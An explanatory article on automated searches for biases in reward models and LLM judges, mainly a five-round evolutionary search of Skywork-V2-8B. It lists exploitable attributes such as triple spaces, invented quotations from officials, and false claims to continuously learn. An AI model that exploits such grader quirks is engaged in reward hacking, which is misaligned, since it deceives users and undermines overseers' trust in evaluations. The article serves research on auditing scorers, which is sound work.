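# Unexpected biases that automated searches have found in reward models and LLM judges

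## Reward models, LLM judges and how a bias in them is measured

Reward models and LLM judges automatically grade the text produced by large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The companies that build LLMs need far more grading than people can supply, so they use a second model to grade the first. The grades affect what the first model learns and how it ranks against its rivals. But the graders also give credit for features that readers don't value, the best known of which is length. Since 2025, several research groups have built automated searches that look for such biases without a fixed list of biases to test. These searches have found some odd ones, including higher scores for text with extra spaces between the words.

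### Two kinds of scorer

A reward model is a language model modified to output a number instead of text. The usual method, described in Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adds a small layer on top of the network that turns its final internal state into one score for a prompt and a response. To provide training data, people compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model called the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards responses that score well. Reward models are also used to pick the best of several responses, filter training data, and search for inputs that make a model misbehave, which is called automated red-teaming (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues,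 *One Bias After Another*, 2026).

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade a response or choose the better of two, often against a rubric, a written list of criteria. *BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) lists building benchmarks, selecting data and evaluating models among its uses. Judges are also now used in training. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained the same small model on medical questions under five different judges, using the same rubrics. The model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, before training and between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on the judge. The difference between the highest and lowest scores after training, 0.043, was larger than the 0.039 gained by training under the least successful judge.

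Reward models and LLM judges can both be called "scorers", but they go wrong in different ways. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, a post from OpenAI, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) note that reward models learn from millions of human preferences and can also absorb quirks of the labelling. A judge follows criteria that anyone can read, but its designers have checked them against only a small set of human preferences.

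### From a reward gap to a probability

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each of two competing items has a strength, and the probability that the first wins is its strength divided by the sum of both. If the strength is the exponential of a score, the division simplifies until only the difference between the scores, d, remains:

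P(first preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the human comparisons, with d as the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one:

loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−d))]

The loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal. A gap of 1.2 in the right direction lowers it to 0.26, and the same gap in the wrong direction raises it to 1.46, so training can reduce the loss most on pairs that the model ranks wrongly.

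The formula also turns any reward gap back into a probability. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 0.5 about 62%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. If a stock phrase at the end of a response lifts its score from 4.0 to 5.2, the gap is 1.2 and the probability is 1/(1+exp(−1.2)), or about 0.77. The reward model in effect predicts that people would pick the version with the phrase 77% of the time. A rise from −10.0 to −8.8 would give the same probability because, as Lambert notes, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

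The conversion needs care because a gap of 1.2 may not mean the same in every reward model, although in theory the loss fixes the units. Depending on the data and the training, one model's scores may spread over a few points and another's over dozens, so a gap that is large in the first can be trivial in the second. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore reports effects as standardised differences, which measure a gap against the spread of the scores, before comparing reward models.

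Averaging reward gaps before converting them to a probability can also mislead. Suppose an attribute raises the reward by 6 in one pair of responses and lowers it by 3.6 in another. The average gap is 1.2, which converts to 77%. But the probabilities for the two pairs are 99.8% and 2.7%, which average 51%. Real gaps also vary widely between pairs. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) plots them for seven formatting features. The average gaps lay between −2.2 and 2.3, while gaps for single pairs ran to about 10 in either direction.

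### What counts as a bias

A scorer "prefers" a response if it gives that response the higher score or picks it. A strong preference is not necessarily a bias, since people may share it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* that scorers chose a version with list formatting 89.5% of the time. People mostly liked the lists too, and the reward models differed from the human majority in only about 15% of those pairs. They differed from it in more than 50% of the pairs for vague answers and for needless jargon.

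Wang and colleagues define a bias as a preference that is consistent, meaning it holds on average over many prompts, and undesirable, meaning people would not endorse it. Researchers knew of two such biases long before the automated searches. One is a preference for longer answers. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), reward has tracked length regardless of quality since the first uses of RLHF, although Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalise wordy answers instead. The other is sycophancy, which means giving a higher score to answers that agree with the user or flatter them.

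Bharadwaj and colleagues asked people to judge what is undesirable, collecting three votes on each of 100 pairs for every feature. That would be impractical for a search that tries hundreds of candidate features, so Wang and colleagues used a stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the reference judge instead. They expect the choice of judge to matter little as long as the judge is capable and broadly shares human values, and they print examples so that readers can check that the biases are obvious.

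That is reasonable for the biases they report, but they may have missed others, since a reference judge cannot reveal a bias that it shares. The three LLM judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested, including an earlier Claude model, chose the sycophantic version in roughly 75 to 85% of pairs, while people chose it about half the time. A search that used one of those judges as its reference would probably have missed sycophancy.

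### Counterfactual pairs

An attribute is a feature of a response that is either present or absent and can be stated in plain language, such as "ends with a stock phrase". Comparing the average scores of responses with and without an attribute is an unreliable way to measure its effect on a reward model's scores, because attributes tend to occur together. If the gloomy responses in a collection also contain more typing errors than the cheerful ones, the comparison measures the effect of the errors as well as the mood. It can then show a large effect of mood even if mood has no effect on the scores.

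Reber and colleagues demonstrated this by adding typing errors only to film reviews that began with a vowel, then scoring all the reviews with a reward model. The simple comparison showed a penalty for starting with a vowel, which grew with the number of errors, even though the first letter should make no difference. The problem also occurs outside contrived data. On several leading reward models, the simple comparison gave much larger effects for length, complexity and helpfulness than their corrected method did. They suggest that some reported length bias may come from how it was measured.

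The remedy is a counterfactual pair: two versions of one response that are meant to differ only in whether the attribute is present. A language model, the rewriter, makes the edit. For an attribute A, Wang and colleagues then compute two numbers:

R(A) = average of (reward with A − reward without A)

J(A) = share of pairs in which the reference judge prefers the version with A, a tie counting as half

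R(A) is the bias strength, in the reward model's own units, and J(A) is the judge win rate. The attribute is a bias if R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, meaning that the reward model rewards the attribute but the reference judge disfavors it.

The estimate now depends on the rewriter, and rewriters also correct things they weren't asked to change. One review with typing errors scored −7.6. The rewriter was asked only to change the opening so it didn't start with a vowel, but it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. When asked to restore the opening vowel, it produced a clean version that also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the two rewrites shows no effect. Reber and colleagues therefore rewrite each text twice and compare the two rewrites. Their proof that this gives the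 right answer assumes that the rewriter's side effects are the same whether it adds or removes the attribute, and that they add to the reward independently of the attribute. The second assumption may fail for some attributes.

Bharadwaj and colleagues adopted the double rewrite. To save money, Wang and colleagues mostly compared the original response with a single rewrite, the design that failed in the vowel experiment. As other safeguards, they told the rewriter to change nothing else, not even mistakes, and used three rewriters from different companies for the final tests. They reasoned that a bias that appears with all three is unlikely to come from one rewriter's habit, though this check would miss a habit that all three share.

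### Error rates

A second measure for LLM judges does not need a reference judge. It uses pairs in which one answer is known to be better, such as a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem. The error rate is the share of pairs on which the judge picks the worse answer. Lai and colleagues have a language model inject the attribute into the worse answer only, run the judge on the pairs again, and count the attribute as a bias if the error rate rises. If a judge errs on 80 of 200 pairs before the change and 96 after it, its error rate rises from 40% to 48%, where random guessing would give 50%.

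Correctness is a more reliable standard than another model's preferences. But the method needs questions with right answers, which excludes much of what people ask chatbots. It would also show the same rise if the rewriter accidentally corrected the worse answer.

The two approaches can also give different impressions of the same attribute. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained a reward model on answers from a legal advice forum and then put a short statement of identity in front of responses. When two responses were otherwise identical, the model preferred the one beginning "I am a man" to the one without it 93% of the time. For "I am a woman", the figure was 99%. But when the statement was added to the worse of two different answers, "I am a man" lowered the model's accuracy from 79% by 3.7 percentage points, while "I am a woman"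 lowered it by 18.

An attribute can therefore settle nearly every tie and still seldom overturn a real difference in quality. For ranking finished models, the error rate is the better measure of the harm a bias does. In training, a policy's responses to one prompt are often very similar, so a bias that reliably breaks ties may be enough to shift the policy.

### Preset lists and open search

Kumar and colleagues chose their openings in advance, and Bharadwaj and colleagues did the same with their five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, used a longer list, injecting 12 types of bias into test items for both reward models and LLM judges. With a preset list, researchers can define each attribute carefully, and the results are comparable because every scorer is given the same test. But they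 cannot find biases that they did not think to include.

In an open search, a language model reads scored responses, or a judge's explanations of its own mistakes, and proposes attributes in plain language for testing. Wang and colleagues searched Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, this way. BiasScope, Lai and colleagues' search of LLM judges, also works this way, starting with seven known biases and adding to them. The more attributes a search tests, the more will pass by luck. Of 300 attributes that have no effect, about 15 will pass a test at the usual 5% level, so a pass is weak evidence of a bias until it has held up on fresh data.

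The biases such a search finds are unexpected only in the sense that nobody had listed the attribute beforehand. Some may be special cases of known biases. For example, a reward model that scores an answer higher for an invented quotation from an official is rewarding made-up detail, and researchers already suspected that RLHF can make answers more convincing without making them more accurate. A bias involving triple spaces between words has no such obvious link to a known one. The model that proposes the attributes was also probably trained on papers about length bias and sycophancy. Wang and colleagues did not tell their model that it was looking for biases in a reward model, because they worried that it would simply recite the known ones.

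## An evolutionary search for biases in the Skywork-V2-8B reward model

Wang and colleagues found the bias towards triple spaces with an evolutionary search, described in a paper they posted in February 2026 and later presented at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. In each round, a language model proposes attributes, and the search tests them using the reward model and the reference judge. The language model then bases its next proposals on the most promising attributes.

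The search targeted Skywork-V2-8B (Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B), a reward model with 8 billion parameters that anyone can download. In March 2026, Fein and colleagues noted that it led the leaderboard of *RewardBench 2* (2025), which tests whether a reward model scores a good answer above several worse ones. In September, *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reprinted an earlier comparison of scores on another test, RM-Bench, in which the model averages 92.8 out of 100. A related model trained on 40 million preference pairs scores 96.0, and a much larger Nvidia model scores 72.2.

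These rankings don't carry over to every task. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) used the model to choose between responses that did and did not draw on stored facts about the user. The model agreed with people on 52.9% of 291 pairs, slightly less than the 55.0% it would have scored by always choosing the response without the stored facts. It chose the response that used the facts in 81.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 45.0%.

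### From topics to candidate attributes

Wang and colleagues began by writing short descriptions of 20 topics, including Python debugging, school mathematics, dream interpretation, political opinions, conspiracy theories and ideas for TikTok videos. A language model then wrote user prompts for each topic, such as a request to confirm that the moon rocks are props. The search runs separately on each topic, so it can find a bias that exists only in answers to political questions, for example. However, invented prompts on chosen topics may not resemble what people really ask.

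Six open models answered the prompts. The largest, from the Qwen family, has 72 billion parameters. The other five have between 1 and 9 billion, which makes them weak even by 2025 standards. Skywork-V2-8B then scored the responses.

Next, a language model read several responses to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposed attributes that might explain the order. The pipeline had inverted the scores by subtracting each one from the highest in the group, so that rewards of 5, 3 and −1 became 0, 2 and 6. It then asked for features that were more common in the low-scoring responses, which were the ones that the reward model had scored highest. The language model, which wasn't told that it was looking for biases, took a low score as a sign of a poor response and therefore tended to look for faults. Any fault it found was one that the reward model might be rewarding. Finally, a clustering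 step merged near-duplicates and left 64 attributes for each topic.

### Five rounds of selection

The search looks for attributes with a high bias strength R(A) and a low judge win rate J(A). Few attributes have both, because most changes that improve a response raise both the reward and the judge win rate, and most changes that worsen it lower both.

In the first round, the pipeline measures the bias strength of each of the 64 attributes on 16 prompts. It then discards up to 40% of the attributes, starting with those that raise the reward least, but keeps any that raise it at all. Next, it uses the reference judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to discard up to 30% more, starting with those the judge favors most, but keeps any that the judge disfavors on balance. Using the judge second saves money, since calls to it were the main expense.

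Sixteen of the remaining attributes go forward, and the pipeline chooses them by Pareto selection, a standard way of handling two goals at once. One attribute dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Take three made-up attributes:

| Attribute | Bias strength | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| B | 1.2 | 0.10 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.30 |

B dominates C because it raises the reward more and the judge disfavors it more. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so they form the first "wave", or Pareto frontier. Once A and B are removed, nothing dominates C, so C belongs to the second wave. The pipeline takes one wave after another until it has filled the 16 places. If the last wave is too big, the attributes in it with the greatest bias strength fill the remaining places.

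Pareto selection compares candidates on both measures without combining them into a single score. A single score would be simpler, but someone would have to decide how many units of reward a drop of 0.1 in the judge win rate is worth. Pareto selection also keeps different sorts of candidates, such as one with a large effect on the reward that the judge rejects slightly more often than not, and one with a modest effect that the judge almost always rejects.

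From the second round on, a language model is shown each surviving attribute's history and the other survivors, and writes four variations of the attribute. The search then tests the 64 variations and their 16 parents on a new sample of 32 prompts. Rounds two to four each keep 16 attributes, and the fifth keeps 10. In total the search tries 320 attributes per topic (64 in the first round and 64 new ones in each of the next four), or 6,400 across all topics.

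### Seventeen candidates and ten significant biases

After a validation step, 17 attributes were left, from seven of the 20 topics: Python debugging, made-up events, the model's consciousness, politics, conspiracy theories, unethical requests and TikTok ideas. The other 13 topics, including medical advice and workplace emails, had none left.

Wang and colleagues measured all 17 again on a final test set, with about 250 pairs per attribute from each of three rewriters: GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast. Each rewriter gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large by chance if the attribute had none. They wanted an effect to show up with at least two of the three, in case one rewriter had made a mistake, so they built the test on the middle p-value:

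corrected p = 2 × (middle p-value) × 17

The factor of 2 comes from the two-out-of-three rule. The 17 is a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies a p-value by the number of tests because more tests give more chances of a lucky result. An attribute passed if its corrected p-value was below 0.01, so the middle p-value had to be below about 0.0003. Correcting for 17 tests rather than all 6,400 attributes is fair as long as the search didn't use the test set.

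| | Judge significantly dislikes it | No significant dislike |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly raises the reward | 10 | 3 |
| No significant rise | 2 | 2 |

The ten attributes in the top left corner meet the definition of a bias. They include triple spaces and an invented quotation from an official. The reward model also prefers the three attributes beside them, but the judge doesn't clearly object to those. One is ending an answer about Python with "Hope this helps!", on which the judge was evenly split with all three rewriters.

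The two-out-of-three rule applies to the reward and to the judge separately, so an attribute can pass even if only one rewriter's versions both raise the reward and are disfavored by the judge. This happened with two of the ten attributes. One, from the conspiracy topic, is encouraging the user to document observations or gather evidence. One rewriter's versions raised the reward, but the judge chose them 55% of the time. The judge disfavored another rewriter's versions, but they didn't raise the reward. Only the third rewriter's versions showed both effects. The other attribute, from the topic of unethical requests, is describing the mistakes that get people caught. The remaining eight attributes show both effects with at least two of the rewriters, which makes them the safer findings.

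### Known formatting preferences as a check

Wang and colleagues tested Skywork-V2-8B for familiar biases involving seven formatting features. They told the rewriters to leave the facts and all other formatting alone. The model favoured only bold text on 512 prompts covering a broad range of subjects, but it also favoured lists on 64 prompts asking for how-to guides.

The result for broad prompts is a little surprising, because the scorers that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested strongly favoured lists. The difference may come from a better reward model or from different prompts. The preference for lists in how-to guides is what one would expect of a sensible reader, since lists make instructions easier to follow. It also supports searching topic by topic, because an average over all prompts would have hidden it.

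### Deep search against flat search

To see whether a simpler search would do just as well as one with several rounds of mutation, Wang and colleagues compared three versions, each of which tried 320 attributes per topic. The first was the five-round search with four variations per survivor, and the second had three rounds with eight variations per survivor. The third was a flat search that started with 64 attributes, had a language model write four variations of each before any testing, tested all 320 once on 32 prompts and kept the best ten.

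To compare the results they needed a score that would not reward finding the same bias ten times in different words. They first drop every attribute whose judge win rate is above a chosen threshold, and sort the rest from the strongest effect on the reward to the weakest. The score is then

sum of R(A) × (1 − s(A))

where s(A) is the similarity in meaning between attribute A and the most similar attribute above it in the list. A language model's numerical representations of the descriptions supply the similarities. Suppose a search finds two attributes with bias strengths of 2.0 and 1.5. If their similarity is 0.8, the score is 2.0 + 1.5 × 0.2 = 2.3. If it is 0.1, the score is 3.35.

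The five-round search did best overall, followed by the three-round search and then the flat search. But each version ran only once, and only six topics produced any attributes to compare. Wang and colleagues say that firm conclusions would need more runs.

Repeated testing could also explain part of the five-round search's advantage, even if its mutations were no better than the original proposals. The two searches tested similar numbers of attribute-prompt combinations, about 11,300 in the five-round search and 10,200 in the flat one. But the five-round search retests its surviving attributes in every round, so an attribute that did well by luck will probably drop out. The flat search tests each attribute only once, so picking the top ten of 320 favours lucky attributes, which are likely to fail validation later. A flat search that used some of its tests to recheck the leading attributes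 would help show how much of the gap comes from retesting.

Politics is not among the six topics, although the main search found three attributes there, including the triple spaces. The five-round version used the same settings as the main search, so a second run can apparently miss a bias that the first one found. Anyone using this method to audit a reward model should probably run it several times.

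### Planted biases

Nobody has a full list of the biases in Skywork-V2-8B, so to measure how many the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted some of their own and checked whether the proposer named them. They chose three attributes that a simple text-matching rule can detect: an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headers, and lists. One copy of a reward model stood in for the biased scorer and another for the reference judge. If a response had the planted attribute, they raised the first copy's score by a fixed amount and lowered the second's by the same amount. They also added random noise to both scores to imitate the effect of everything else in a response.

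The search often found the planted bias, even when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. But if the scores carry almost no information about the attribute and the proposer names it anyway, it isn't getting the idea from the scores. Wang and colleagues conclude that the proposer also suggests attributes that don't separate high scores from low ones. A language model asked for the faults of chatbot answers might well mention "Certainly!" without seeing any scores. So the test is good evidence that the search will consider well-known faults, but weaker evidence that it can infer unfamiliar ones from the rewards. Each success rate also comes from only ten trials.

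The proposer's success depended heavily on how often the attribute occurred in the sampled responses. It did best when a fair number of responses had the attribute and a fair number did not. An attribute that none of the responses has is hard to propose because the proposer has no examples of it.

Yet five of the 17 final attributes, including triple spaces, had a frequency of 0.0% in the original responses. The proposer is unlikely to have found these by reading the ranked responses. They more likely arose in later rounds as variations on other attributes. If so, they support the evolutionary design better than the comparison with the flat search does. This also suggests that a search is most likely to miss the most peculiar biases, since finding them depends on producing the right variation by chance.

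Wang and colleagues conclude that they probably haven't missed any bias that is both obvious and pervasive, but that many others remain. That seems right, given that the search found no biases in 13 topics.

### What else the rewriter changes

The most serious doubt about the results concerns the counterfactual pairs. The version without the attribute is normally the original response, often written by a very small model. The version with the attribute has been rewritten by GPT-5 mini or another much stronger model. If the stronger model improves the text while adding the attribute, the higher reward may be due to the improvement.

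The double rewrite that Reber and colleagues use in RATE is meant to cancel out such improvements.

One sample text shows how much a second rewrite can change the estimated effect of length. A reward model called ArmoRM gave 0.117 to a forum answer about the history of shooter games, which begins without capital letters. The rewriter was supposed to make the answer longer and change nothing else, but it also tidied the prose, and the score rose to 0.155. When it shortened the longer version, the score fell to 0.147. The estimated effect of length is 0.038 with the single rewrite, which compares the first two scores, but only 0.007 with the double rewrite, which compares the last two. Most of the apparent reward for length probably came from the tidying.

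The single rewrite is not always so misleading. In another experiment, Reber and colleagues replaced the reward model with a program that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, whose output should hardly depend on a review's length. They assembled sets of reviews in which the share of positive reviews that were long rose from 50% to 100%. A plain comparison of averages showed a large effect of length that grew with this imbalance. The single-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero but drifted downwards as the imbalance grew, while the double-rewrite estimate did not drift. The single rewrite is most misleading when the original texts have faults that the rewriter tends to correct, as in the earlier experiment with typing errors. Responses from models with 1 to 9 billion parameters could well have such faults.

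Wang and colleagues ran several checks on their pairs:

- **Presence of the attribute.** GPT-5 mini found the attribute in at least 91.8% of the rewritten responses for 16 of the 17 attributes. The exception was long, multi-sentence bullets in TikTok ideas, at 77.3%.
- **Size of the edit.** GPT-5 mini also graded how minimal the edits were on a scale from 1 to 10. Between 95% and 99% of the pairs got a 9 or a 10, depending on the rewriter.
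- **Recognisability.** A language model looked at pairs and guessed which attribute the rewriter had added. Another model rated 93% of the guesses as essentially or exactly right.
- **Agreement between rewriters.** The changes in reward from any two rewriters had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.53, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

The first three checks make it unlikely that the rewriters were rewriting whole answers. The pairs that Wang and colleagues print also appear to contain only small edits, with bare refusals such as "I can't help with that" unchanged except for one added sentence. But even a small edit can introduce the rewriter's style, and a sentence written by GPT-5 mini may raise a clumsy answer's score whatever the sentence is about. None of the checks includes a placebo, such as asking the rewriters to add a neutral sentence, which would show how much of the gain comes from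 adding any well-written text.

The rewriters' results agree only moderately. Their correlation is about 0.5, so one rewriter's results account for roughly a quarter of the variation in another's. For some attributes, the averages also differ widely. Long bullets in TikTok ideas raised the reward by 6.4 with one rewriter, and by 0.3 and 1.0 with the others. This attribute did not pass the final test, so using three rewriters worked as intended in that case. For triple spaces, the three averages are nearly equal, as they should be for a mechanical edit that leaves little room for style. Findings that involve adding new sentences most need a double rewrite.

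A smaller problem is that some of the original responses already had the attribute. The share was low for most attributes but reached 33% for telling a believer in a conspiracy theory that vigilance is a sign of responsible scepticism. Adding an attribute to a response that already has it changes little, so these pairs make a bias look weaker than it is.

A second rewrite would probably have been affordable for the final test, which involved only about 13,000 pairs, since Reber and colleagues paid roughly $60 to rewrite 25,000 film reviews twice. Leaving it out is understandable during the search, which covered thousands of attributes.

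### A language model as reference judge

The procedure doesn't guarantee that the reference judge is right and the reward model wrong. Wang and colleagues point out that the same pipeline could compare any two models and find attributes that one favors and the other disfavors, even if neither model is better. The ten biases are therefore, strictly speaking, disagreements between Skywork-V2-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Because the search selects in every round for attributes that Claude disfavors, it will tend to pick up any unusual biases Claude has against particular attributes, along with the reward model's mistakes.

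This hardly matters for some of the ten attributes. Claude chose the version with triple spaces in about 2% of pairs, and few people would disagree. It was much less decided about answers that open with a promise of objective analysis "without personal or political bias", which it preferred in 36 to 41% of pairs. Human readers might prefer either version. In other cases, Claude may be a better judge than a casual reader. One attribute is a claim by the chatbot that it continuously learns from its interactions. This is generally false of the models that wrote these responses, but the claim might appeal to a reader who didn't know that.

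Collecting human votes would be practical at the end of the search, if not during it. The scheme that Bharadwaj and colleagues used would take 3,000 votes to cover all ten attributes. So far, the only evidence that people dislike these attributes is Claude's choices and the printed sample pairs.

The cost of calling Claude also limited the search to one family of reward models, Skywork-V2. Wang and colleagues say that others need testing, including generative reward models, which give their verdicts as text. As of December 2026, no one else seems to have published a repeat of the search. *Reward Bias Substitution* lists redundant spaces and invented details among the known biases of reward models, but cites only the original search for them. *RewardExplainer* (2026) looked for biases in another reward model, RM-Mistral-7B, but used a different method.

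## What the Skywork search found, from extra spaces to invented quotations

The bias towards triple spaces goes back to one typing error. A sampled response to a political question contained a typo, and over four rounds the search developed it into an attribute that few people would have thought to test. Wang and colleagues print the line of descent, with the scores from each round's training prompts:

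| Round | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 2 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 3 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 4 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The first two attributes lowered the reward, so they were not biases. They survived because Pareto selection also favours a low judge win rate, and theirs was 0.00, the lowest possible. A search that dropped every attribute that lowered the reward would have lost this line of attributes in the first round. The early scores also suggest that Skywork-V2-8B does not reward careless typing in general, since misspelt and doubled words lowered the reward, but those two scores come from only 16 and 32 prompts.

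### Where triple spaces raise the reward

On the test set, triple spaces raised the reward by 1.27 when GPT-5 mini made the edit, by 1.20 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and by 1.00 with Grok 4.1 Fast. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the reference judge, almost always rejected the triple-spaced version. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 1.27 means the reward model predicts a 78% chance that people prefer the triple-spaced version.

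The gaps for individual pairs vary widely around that average. The margin of error is ±0.30 over about 250 pairs, which implies a standard deviation of about 2.4. If the gaps roughly follow a bell curve, the extra spaces lowered the reward in about three pairs out of ten, and converting each gap to a percentage before averaging would give about 67%.

The effect also depends heavily on the topic. Wang and colleagues tested triple spaces on all 20 topics and found the largest reward gain, 2.37, among users who wanted a conspiracy theory affirmed. That gain corresponds to a 91% chance that the triple-spaced version is preferred. Questions about the model's consciousness came next, at 2.31. For workplace emails, the same edit lowered the reward by 3.68, which reduces that chance to 2.5%. Triple spaces clearly raised the reward in 11 topics and clearly lowered it in seven. The other two, how-to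 guides and emotional support, showed no clear effect.

The average change is +0.07 when every topic is weighted equally, so a test on a broad mixture of prompts would probably have found nothing, even though the effect within single topics is among the larger ones in the study.

Extra spaces can break code or garble a formula, which may explain why the reward fell by 2.20 for Python debugging, 1.42 for school mathematics and 1.21 for simple webpages. But it also fell by 2.34 for short explanations of scientific concepts, which are plain prose. Wang and colleagues report the bias in most, but not all, topics where users want conversational text.

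One guess is that unusual spacing blurs the features the reward model relies on and so pulls every score towards the middle, raising poor responses and lowering good ones. This would fit both ends of the list, since the topics with the largest gains are ones where small chatbots often refuse or add disclaimers, while emails, which lose the most, are something small chatbots write fairly well. Nobody seems to have tested this. A sufficient test would compare, within one topic, the gains of responses that originally scored low with those of responses that scored high.

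Earlier work gives the guess some support. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) made small edits to both responses in a pair, such as putting spaces around every punctuation mark, and checked whether reward models still ranked the better response first. One reward model that they trained in the standard way chose the better response in 93.6% of ordinary chat pairs before the edits and 78.3% after them. Some edits left the ranking mostly intact but changed the rewards drastically. Formatting noise was therefore already known to disturb reward models, and the new finding is that a particular kind of noise reliably raises the reward in some topics.

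### All 17 attributes

The table gives the results for every attribute that reached the final test. Each cell lists the figures for GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast, in that order. "One rewriter" marks the two attributes that passed even though only GPT-5 mini's rewrites both raised the reward and lowered the judge's preference.

| Topic | Attribute | Change in reward | Judge win rate | Verdict |
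|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | "Notes:" section in each docstring | 0.77, 0.56, 0.26 | 0.43, 0.50, 0.35 | Neither effect clear |
| Python | Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0.96, 0.93, 0.88 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | Rewarded, no clear dislike |
| Made-up events | Claims to have run a search | 2.68, 0.19, 0.67 | 0.56, 0.46, 0.34 | Neither effect clear |
| Made-up events | Unsourced quotation from an official | 1.29, 1.24, 1.10 | 0.18, 0.14, 0.08 | Bias |
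| Consciousness | Technical asides in brackets | 2.16, 1.47, 1.54 | 0.36, 0.39, 0.26 | Bias |
| Consciousness | Claims to "continuously learn" | 0.84, 0.95, 0.57 | 0.12, 0.11, 0.12 | Bias |
| Consciousness | Cognitive psychology vocabulary | 2.22, 0.42, 0.24 | 0.21, 0.29, 0.23 | Disliked, reward unclear |
| Politics | Opens by promising objective analysis | 1.16, 1.33, 1.32 | 0.36, 0.41, 0.40 | Bias |
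| Politics | Triple spaces between words | 1.27, 1.20, 1.00 | 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | Bias |
| Politics | "What would change my view" sentence | 3.08, 1.99, 1.71 | 0.43, 0.59, 0.33 | Rewarded, no clear dislike |
| Conspiracy | Praises vigilance as responsible scepticism | 0.24, 1.05, 0.39 | 0.22, 0.36, 0.09 | Bias |
| Conspiracy | Suggests a mental health professional | 2.80, 3.20, 2.46 | 0.21, 0.26, 0.17 | Bias |
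| Conspiracy | Encourages gathering evidence | 1.73, 2.08, −0.17 | 0.32, 0.55, 0.11 | Bias, one rewriter |
| Unethical requests | Checklist for reporting the behaviour | 2.07, 1.77, 0.58 | 0.12, 0.33, 0.16 | Bias |
| Unethical requests | Mistakes that get people caught | 1.87, 1.57, 0.12 | 0.23, 0.57, 0.21 | Bias, one rewriter |
| TikTok ideas | Silent or natural-sound variant of each idea | 3.06, 2.01, 0.01 | 0.42, 0.51, 0.44 | Rewarded, no clear dislike |
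| TikTok ideas | Long bullets of several sentences | 6.37, 0.27, 0.99 | 0.33, 0.18, 0.27 | Disliked, reward unclear |

### Invented evidence

In the made-up events topic, users ask about plausible events that never happened, such as a game update that secretly let PlayStation and PC users play together. A good chatbot answers that it knows of no such event. Skywork-V2-8B scored responses 1.1 to 1.3 higher when the rewriter added a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or organisation. In one example, the chatbot had said only that it could not provide information about specific newspaper articles, and the rewriter added a denial from the newspaper's editor-in-chief, "Jane Doe". In another, the rewriter took the chatbot's own statement that it could not verify something and attributed it, in quotation marks, to the company that made the game.

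Wang and colleagues suspected that the quotation was one example of a wider preference for made-up detail. Before looking at the test results, they wrote their own attribute, which was to include specific, false details about the fictitious event that are not obviously wrong. Adding such details raised the reward by 2.52, about twice as much as the quotation, but the judge preferred the version with them in only 15.6% of pairs. They also told the rewriters not to turn a refusal into an answer or an answer into a refusal, which makes it less likely that the reward model was just rewarding an attempt to answer.

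They caution from this case that, in general, the description a search arrives at may be a special case of a broader bias, or may only tend to occur together with the feature the reward model responds to. The measured effect can be real even if its label is too narrow, so they recommend reading the attributes and the pairs by hand. The label matters to developers because filtering unsourced quotations out of the training data would do little about invented dates, names or statistics.

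Fein and colleagues compared plain answers such as "The answer is 12" with versions that began by admitting uncertainty. All five reward models in their study, including Skywork-V2-8B, preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer with the admission. When the correct answer carried the admission and the wrong one did not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. An invented quotation also makes a doubtful answer sound certain, so this result and the quotation result may have a common cause.

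The preference for confidence is still partly related to accuracy. Fein and colleagues also appended a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers and checked which label each reward model scored highest. For Skywork-V2-8B, higher labels tended to go with questions the model got right. The correlation was a modest 0.35, but it was the best of the five models.

Another candidate bias from the search favored a second form of invented evidence, the chatbot's claim to have just looked the matter up. The results did not confirm this bias. GPT-5 mini's versions gained 2.68, but Claude Haiku's gained 0.19 and Grok's 0.67, and the judge slightly preferred GPT-5 mini's versions to the originals.

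### Disclaimers, jargon and a friendly sign-off

Several attributes concern how the chatbot describes itself. Claiming to "continuously learn" from conversations raised the reward by 0.6 to 0.95, but the judge rejected responses that made this claim in nearly nine pairs out of ten. A response to a political question gained 1.2 to 1.3 if it opened by promising objective, unbiased analysis. A chatbot can make this promise whether or not its analysis is objective. The promise could still help readers by signaling that no opinion will follow, which may be why Claude rejected it less often.

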